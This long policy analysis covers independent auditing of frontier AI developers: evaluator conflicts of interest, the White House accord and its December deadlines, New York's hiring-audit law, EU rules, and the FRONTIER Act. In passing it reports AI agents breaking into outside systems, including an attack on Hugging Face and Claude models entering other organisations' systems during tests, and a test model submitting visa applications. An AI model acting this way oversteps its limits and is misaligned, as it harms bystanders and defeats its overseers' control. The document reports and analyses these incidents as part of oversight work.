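AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that developers' former staff are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a large model knows where its faults are likely to be, and few people outside the leading companies have trained one. Excluding everyone with a tie to a developer would remove many of the best evaluators. It makes more sense to disclose the ties and keep evaluators off cases in which a close relative or recent employer has a direct interest.

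Critics have also attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The concern here is that an evaluator who already expects a catastrophe may be too harsh rather than too lenient, and refusing developers' money does not address this.

#### Accredited firms

An accreditation scheme requires a developer to choose its auditor from a list of firms that meet set standards, and it can remove firms that do bad work. AI companies already use something similar for their internal procedures. Anthropic cites its certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as independent validation of how it handles risk. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it is weak evidence about how any particular model behaves.

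Gujarat's old system for auditing factory pollution shows why accreditation may not be enough. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could remove auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the pollution readings, apparently because the factories chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work.

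Financial auditing has stricter rules. Since 2002, American law has put the auditors of public companies under a body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The law also limits the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar limit for AI could force a consultancy to choose between promoting a developer's models and auditing them. That would remove much of Accenture's conflict of interest, but large firms might then give up auditing AI models, since selling AI services may well earn them more.

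#### Government testers

A government tester doesn't need developers' fees, but politicians control its budget and staff. The American tester, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its programme with Accenture.

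In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

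Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the White House wants AI companies to police themselves, and a report that they had failed would be inconvenient. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement has changed its findings. A legal duty to publish would help, as would a director whom the government could dismiss only for misconduct.

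Government testers can work well in other industries. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results, which buyers can use without knowing anything about the agency's budget. CAISI doesn't currently offer the public anything comparable.

#### Pooled funding

Pooled funding with assigned auditors is the closest of these options to what worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a fund, voluntarily or through a levy, and the fund would hire the auditors. The fund also has to decide which developer each auditor examines. Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment without assignment would still let factories shop around for a favourable auditor, and AI developers could do the same.

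A company can stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report. A levy would prevent that but would require a law. In either case, developers would have too much influence over the fund if they appointed its board, and an agency as exposed to political pressure as CAISI might not be much better at running it. A board whose members serve fixed terms, publish their reasons for assigning auditors and have not recently worked for developers would be safer, but the small pool of experts would make it hard to fill.

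Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise and little reason to be lenient. But they also have reason to exaggerate each other's faults and learn each other's secrets, so few companies are likely to agree to such reviews.

Developers could copy the Gujarat experiment's random rechecks without waiting for a fund or a law. Anthropic, for example, already works with both Accenture and METR. It could store the model versions that Accenture tests, let METR repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling Accenture which ones, and publish any differences. Accenture would then know that METR, which has no stake in selling Claude, might check its work. Anthropic would still have chosen both evaluators, though, and the checks would miss questions that neither of them asked.

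## What leads large firms to accept outside review without a law

Anthropic chose to hire Accenture and give METR access, and OpenAI chose to admit four outside evaluators. Economists have a theory of why a company would volunteer for inspection even without a legal requirement or good intentions. The theory fits AI safety poorly in several ways, which may explain why frontier developers gave outsiders so little access before 2026.

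### Why silence looks bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the theory in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers, but can't fake the proof. The best seller gains most from proving its quality, so it does. Buyers then realise that the best product is not among the unproven ones, so they offer less for those. The next-best seller now loses money by staying silent, so it proves its quality too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower-quality seller in turn. If proof is free, every seller except the worst has a reason to offer it, so buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

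Reviews cost money, so in practice the process stops before it reaches the bottom. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and a review that reveals a firm's true quality costs the firm 10. If no firm submits to review, buyers pay every firm 50. Any firm above 60 then gains by submitting, because it earns its true quality minus 10. Once those firms submit, the average quality of the unreviewed firms is 30, so every firm above 40 gains by submitting. That lowers the unreviewed average to 20, and firms above 30 submit too. The cutoff keeps falling in smaller steps and settles at 20.

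The stopping point is the quality t at which a firm earns the same whether it submits to review or stays silent. If a review costs c, submitting earns the firm t − c. Staying silent earns it t/2, the average quality of the silent firms, which range from 0 to t. The two are equal when t = 2c. At a cost of 10, the worst 20% of firms stay silent. At a cost of 40, the worst 80% do, and a firm with a quality of 75 gets the same price as a firm with a quality of 5. At a cost of 50 or more, even the best firm gains nothing by submitting.

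Fear of lawsuits could raise the cost that far, since a published finding may be used in court. But a firm that expects a clean report has less to fear. If the cost falls steadily from 40 for the worst firm to 10 for the best, only the worst half stay silent. However, a developer often doesn't know what a search would find. Facebook didn't know this about the formula behind its news feed. Such a company can't count on a clean report and may prefer not to search.

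### Where the theory breaks down

The example assumes that every buyer checks whether a firm has had a review. If only half check, and the others pay 50 regardless, a review is worth half as much to the firm. If a review costs 10, the worst 40% of firms then stay silent instead of the worst 20%, as they would if every buyer checked and a review cost 20.

It also assumes that the review gets the answer right. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds half of these faults and never raises a false alarm. The best tools in AuditBench succeeded roughly half the time. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%, and buyers may not pay enough extra for that to cover the cost of the audit. A developer that suspects a fault also has an even chance of passing, so it may volunteer along with developers whose models are sound.

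A firm that can pick its auditor can look for a lenient one, as polluting factories in Gujarat apparently did, or commission several reviews and publish only the best. Buyers who know this will discount every favorable report, so an honest firm will gain less from getting one.

The theory fits AI safety worst when the people harmed aren't the buyers. Buyers pay for what a product does for them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a bystander. Most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI wasn't selling, so no customer could have punished the company by paying less for it. A hospital choosing a sepsis alarm has a much better reason to pay for a review, because it will have to deal with the false alarms.

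### Customers, insurers, investors and staff

Customers seem to have led sellers of hiring software to accept outside review. HireVue and pymetrics both did, and pymetrics advertised its review to employers, who could face discrimination claims themselves. Frontier developers have mostly offered business customers something narrower, such as the ISO certificate Anthropic cites for its management system.

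Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Desai's company sells such assessments, but the advice is sound. She describes a new product from the American accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Testing this often would partly address the complaint that audits go out of date.

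Many customers have other priorities. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that some American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to save money and to protect themselves from competition by frontier developers. An audit of Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't address either concern.

Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to want an honest audit report, because they pay if it is wrong. They have also long paid for safety tests. American insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI company until an auditor the insurer chose had examined it, which would also stop the company from looking for a more lenient auditor.

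Pressure from insurers would probably work better on small companies than on frontier developers. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much can pay most ordinary claims itself, and insurers may refuse to cover catastrophic ones at any price. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators as a way to meet the White House accord, not an insurer's terms.

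The evidence on investors is mixed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected a listing to add pressure. But Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, and people still bought the shares when they went on sale in November (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Anthropic had brought in METR the month before, which may have reassured some buyers, but the size of the sale doesn't show that it did.

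Investors may discourage a developer from acting on an audit. Olson reports that after the leading companies endorsed a possible pause in development in September, global markets dipped as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economies. Delaying a profitable release because of an audit costs shareholders money immediately, and the company's accounts don't show the benefit of any accident the delay prevents.

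Developers also compete for researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly for that reason. Their departure gave OpenAI a reason to accept outside review in 2021, but it promised employee-like access only in 2026. Within weeks of that promise, it dismissed three safety researchers. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the risk of deterring other recruits did not prevent them. Recruitment may matter more at Anthropic, where many employees believe their own product could be catastrophic, but its influence is hard to separate from the views of the company's leaders.

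### Lawsuits, rivals and the threat of regulation

Fear of liability can lead a company to accept an audit or avoid one. Before an accident, this fear is a reason to avoid written findings. After an accident, the company will have to explain its safeguards anyway.

OpenAI now faces lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI broke California's law on computer access and can't excuse itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without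 safeguards*).

If a court asks what a developer should have foreseen, the developer can use an earlier audit to show that it took care, provided it fixed what the auditor found. If it ignored the findings, the other side can use them as strong evidence against it.

A company that refuses audits still learns of problems, because its own staff report them in writing. The New York Times reported in September, partly from company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a company already has damaging documents, so an outside audit adds less to its legal risk than it would at a company without them.

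OpenAI made its promises two months before California sued, so the suit can't have caused them. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on the day of the suit, but it must have negotiated them beforehand. Executives may have expected some kind of suit, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The suit is more likely to affect how OpenAI handles its evaluators' findings from now on, since their reports could become evidence.

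The timing fits the influence of rivals much better. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. By the end of that weekend, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google had all endorsed a possible pause. Altman's promise of employee-like access followed within days. This is roughly what Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies, because refusing outside access looks worse once a competitor has allowed it. However, these companies were all also reacting to the same attack and the same METR report, and might have acted without Amodei.

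Companies may also volunteer to forestall stricter law. They made similar promises to the previous administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that 15 companies made voluntary commitments in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. The 2023 commitments included testing by outside experts before release. They didn't prevent government action, since President Biden issued an executive order that built on them later that year. Two years after the companies made these commitments, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access.

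### The talks on a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American-led body to set standards for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing such a body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the body would test advanced models before release.

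The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay. At least three companies were therefore interested in some form of shared review before the public promises of September, so those promises were not purely a reaction to that month's headlines.

Meta was less keen on an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

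FINRA has powers that a voluntary version for AI developers would lack. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A broker expelled for misconduct loses much of its business, but an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. A developer that expected bad results from a review could also decline to join.

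Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails, a duty to fix what testers find, and clear responsibility for each step.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI services on a huge scale, are not among them,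 and neither is any Chinese developer.

The accord describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
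- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and to stop their models from hacking other systems.

This covers part of Bogen's list, since someone inside each company has to make sure problems get fixed. But the auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it, so customers could learn that a developer has an auditor without learning what the auditor found. In Grossman and Milgrom's theory, good firms stand out because buyers see the result. If all six companies hire an auditor and keep the report private, buyers won't be able to tell the good ones from the bad.

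The accord also doesn't define who may carry out the assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. The accord doesn't seem to rule out her example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them.

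Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, and he told reporters the companies should police themselves. He also seemed doubtful about inspection in general, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The agreement mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the agreement "a start". But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and Basu reads this as a claim that the job is done.

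A government task force has since put some pressure on the signatories. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

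### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. The table combines the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, with the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

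| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | Who qualifies as an auditor, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the minimum must be |
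| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year, anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company that has none will have to explain why. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators in November, so they have less to do to meet the first deadline than a company starting from nothing.

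Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that its controls must meet. An experienced auditor could use that month to push for better standards, but a company could also choose an auditor who seems likely to accept whatever standards it writes. Because each company sets its own standards, two companies could both pass while controlling their models very differently.

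Good auditors are scarce, so less than four weeks is also a short time to find one. Critics cited by Olson say that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic should disqualify it from evaluating Anthropic's competitors. Some well-connected people in Washington told Axios they were considering starting their own evaluation firms. New firms would ease the shortage, but they would have no track record, and their first customers would be the companies they audit.

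Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may save time, but it could make it harder for officials to see which company is falling behind.

### Why the companies changed their minds

Even critics of Amodei's proposals tend to accept that he believes in them. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said Amodei was surely sincere but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Concern for safety explains Anthropic's conduct reasonably well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI brought in outsiders only after a public attack, despite earlier internal warnings. Its executives may have learned something from the attack that they had not taken seriously before, and they may also have been trying to repair the company's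 reputation.

Reputation could also have mattered to Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Google, Nvidia and xAI don't appear in Mascellino's account of recent disclosures, yet they signed the same accord. A request from the president and a commitment with no penalties are probably enough to explain why they signed.

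Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley suspect a commercial motive. They argue that the leading developers want regulation because a slowdown they negotiate themselves could preserve their lead. That would work only if the rules bound newcomers, and the accord binds nobody. Compulsory audits would do more to keep competitors out, since an audit costing $1 million is trivial for OpenAI but a serious expense for a start-up. OpenAI has backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators, which fits this suspicion but also fits a sincere wish for every developer to face the same scrutiny.

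The commercial explanation fits Amodei's proposals less well than it fits OpenAI's support for the bill, because the federal law he wants would not protect Anthropic from lawsuits or stricter state laws.

If the companies mainly wanted to avoid regulation, they should have welcomed the accord and opposed anything stronger. Meta comes closest to this pattern, given Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump, though he also said the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for legislation. The companies also faced little threat of federal regulation in September. Trump opposed new federal rules, Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

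The companies' responses when evaluators asked for specific terms are better evidence of their motives than the agreements they signed. OpenAI granted less access than Altman had promised, and according to Reuters' sources, both OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The most likely explanation is that both companies want outsiders to help find dangerous faults but also want to decide how much the public hears about them. If they had wanted only good publicity, they could have hired an evaluator less likely than METR to embarrass them. Concern for safety doesn't fully explain the bargaining over publication either, although some of it may have been meant to protect real secrets.

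## Whether legal audit duties produce real scrutiny

The six companies that signed the White House accord can still decide how much of it to carry out. A law removes that choice only if it applies to them. Under New York City's Local Law 144, the best-studied audit law, each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must publish a summary of a yearly bias audit and tell candidates who live in the city about its hiring tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

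The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with the law, though a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that figure against it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

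The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. Suppose a retailer scores every applicant with software and also has a recruiter read each CV. The retailer needs an audit if the score counts for more than the CV, but not if the two count equally. Only the retailer knows how its recruiters weigh them, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt.

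In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The study couldn't determine how many of the rest broke the law. An employer with no report may not use a hiring tool, may use one that falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

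Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers' discretion may explain this too, because an employer with a bad ratio could decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing. The published audits would then look good even if hiring tools in general were biased.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools, and the duty to obtain an audit gave them little power over vendors that did not want to help.

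The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

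Complaints are a poor way to find employers that don't send notices, because an applicant who never got a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them. A year of unlawful use could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000, but publishing a bad ratio was probably legally riskier than publishing nothing.

The department broadly accepted the Comptroller's recommendations. Better handling of complaints should catch some employers that plainly break the law, but it won't reach those that have interpreted the law as not covering them. The city could reach them by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement that either links to its audit or explains why it doesn't need one. Investigators could then check the explanations, and it would be much easier to punish an employer for a false explanation than for saying nothing.

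### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies less room to claim an exemption, because the European Commission names the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to its data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the company other services on the same subject in the previous year. The company must publish the report, but can remove confidential information. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

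Platforms mostly hired large accounting and consulting firms. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's owner chose Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist. The auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties, so paying for the audit did not guarantee a clean report. A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't and what it will do instead, and platforms have done both.

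A bad audit therefore leads to a written argument that outsiders can read, and the Commission decides whether to punish anyone. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not depend on the audits. The Commission had opened the investigation behind it in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. One of the violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that forbade scraping. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for scraping.

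The harder question for these auditors is what to measure. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, points out that the Act refers to "systemic risks to fundamental rights" without defining when a risk is too high. Whoever sets the scope can therefore concentrate on the issues that threaten the platform least. Deloitte proposed using its own methods because the law didn't specify any. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, has said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms are too varied and widespread for any simple template.

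### European rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk systems. Developers of hiring software can mostly assess it themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds the requirement to involve outsiders.

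Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models and to give them adequate access. The code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without one if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find any. Few qualified evaluators are available, so this second exception could apply often. As in New York, the company first decides for itself whether it needs an outside evaluator, though here the Commission can ask for its reasoning.

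Signatories to the code send their detailed safety reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce a serious risk. Outsiders may therefore learn less about an evaluator's findings under the code than they would from a platform audit under the Digital Services Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about evaluators. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

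Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents hacked other systems during tests.

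The companies may have a good legal defence. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers believe a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act. If they are right, the Act covers a model once the company sells it, but not the testing during which these incidents happened. The exemption makes sense for university experiments that affect nobody else, but it is much harder to justify for a test that broke into another company's computers.

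### State laws in America

US states have proposed mandatory audits of AI developers since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required yearly third-party audits of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed in 2025, does not require audits.

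Three states went further in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of the states' measures and clearly favours them.

- Illinois passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to obtain an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping the results and on publishing them.
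- California passed SB 813, which tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or carrying out audits.
- Virginia passed HB 797, which asks a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors. A licensing bill could follow in 2027.

Only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. California is building the auditing profession first, which could prevent the confusion New York had over who counts as an auditor. But its ban on unregistered auditors could block independent testing if officials interpret "audit" broadly. A rule meant to keep out incompetent consultants shouldn't also keep out researchers like Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested face-analysis software without registering with anyone.

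Massachusetts may demand more than any of these. A state Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no step after the House referred the bill to two committees that day.

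The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains two audit duties, both of which apply to the largest developers. A compliance audit checks whether a developer does what it promised in its published safety framework, and verification assesses whether those promises are good enough.

| | Compliance audit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
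| Who does it | A competent third party, with no financial interest between it and the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | The same, with narrower restrictions; the report must describe any important limits |
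| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, but officials can ask for a review of redactions |
| Penalty for the developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Several of the bill's provisions would have helped METR at OpenAI. Verification covers models that a company uses only internally. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so under the bill's formal procedure the developer can't negotiate over drafts that officials haven't seen. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about the findings, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough.

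A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use, initially for up to 45 days, and that disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million a day. Voluntary arrangements give an evaluator's warning far less force.

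The verifier's standard is less impressive. Under the bill, the verifier judges whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expects a model to cure cancer could accept very large risks. The bill counts only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that misjudges emergencies.

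A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approves prove inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give it a strong reason to put criticism in writing. But injured people could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Most of the pressure on verifiers would therefore come from the Commerce Department, which might have to judge them for years without a catastrophe to learn from.

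The department could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. These resemble the surprise checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require them to be random or carried out by a different organisation. The text on compliance audits is also muddled, because one clause gives officials the redacted report and another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

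Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, identifies two loopholes. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion without needing a verifier if its revenue stayed low enough. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. A company that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power could avoid the law altogether.

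The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new audit duties on frontier developers. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws like those in Illinois, California and New York. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first available verifier, developers would have up to a year to hire one. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the federal one begins.

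### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

Before it backed the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI proposed a federal requirement that developers submit models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre couldn't block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the centre missed a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore have depended on the centre's staff and tools. The centre's budget is small, so it might have missed deadlines, leaving developers free to release models before testing was finished.

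*What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Lori Trahan's office compiled in July, quotes researchers, campaigners and policy institutes but no large AI developer. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits, at a meeting with lawmakers in September. OpenAI had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

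Anthropic, by contrast, had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

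The draft FRONTIER Act sounds much the same but leaves out the licensing. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

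King argues that competition would help, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also call a verifier slow for being thorough. King can reasonably reply that a careless verifier would lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act, though Anthropic's draft had no comparable safeguard.

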